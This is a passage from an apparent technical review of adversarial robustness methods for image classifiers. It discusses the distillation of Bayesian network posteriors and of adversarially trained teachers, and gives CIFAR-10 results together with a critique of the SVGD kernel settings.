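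Distillation trains a new model to imitate a set of existing ones. Wang, Vicol and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Distillation of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, trained a generator to produce new sets of weights resembling samples from Langevin training. This removes the need to store the samples, but averaging still requires a pass through each generated network. They also tested defence against attacks and reported no loss in performance from distillation, which shows only that the generator preserved whatever robustness the samples had.

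Hamidi and Ye distil three large, adversarially trained teachers into one small student. They use SVGD on the attacked images, not on the weights. Each teacher receives a different attacked version of the same image, and the method combines the teachers' logits, giving more weight to those with higher losses. The student learns to match the combined logits as well as the correct label. These are the results for a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

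| Training | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| One teacher, SVGD inputs | 51.09% | 42.02% |
| Two teachers, SVGD inputs | 58.32% | 50.49% |
| Three teachers, SVGD inputs | 64.20% | 54.80% |
| Three teachers, PGD inputs | 57.02% | 50.51% |
| Three teachers, existing method (RSLAD) | 57.62% | 52.27% |

Robustness was therefore measured here with a standard strong attack. The student's lead over RSLAD shrinks from 6.6 points under PGD to 2.5 under AutoAttack. The student scores higher under PGD than the roughly 55% interpolated for IG-BNN, with about a fourteenth of the weights and one forward pass per prediction. The architectures and attack settings differ, so the comparison is only rough. The student's robustness is surprising, because the method as described trains it only on clean images.

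With the printed settings, the repulsion in SVGD has no effect. The kernel is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²) with σ = 0.001, and the attacked images start at random points within 8/255 of the original. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the average squared distance between two such points is about 2, so the kernel value is around exp(−1,000,000), which a computer rounds to zero. Each image therefore follows its own gradient, without the sign function that PGD uses. Replacing these inputs with PGD inputs lowers both scores in the table, but the gain over PGD may come from the gentler and more varied attacks, with no contribution from SVGD.

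Distillation also doesn't reduce the computation needed for training. Twenty attack steps on three images take at least 60 passes per minibatch, all through teachers much larger than the student. Distillation makes most sense when a defender trains once and then needs many predictions, or needs to run the classifier on a small device.
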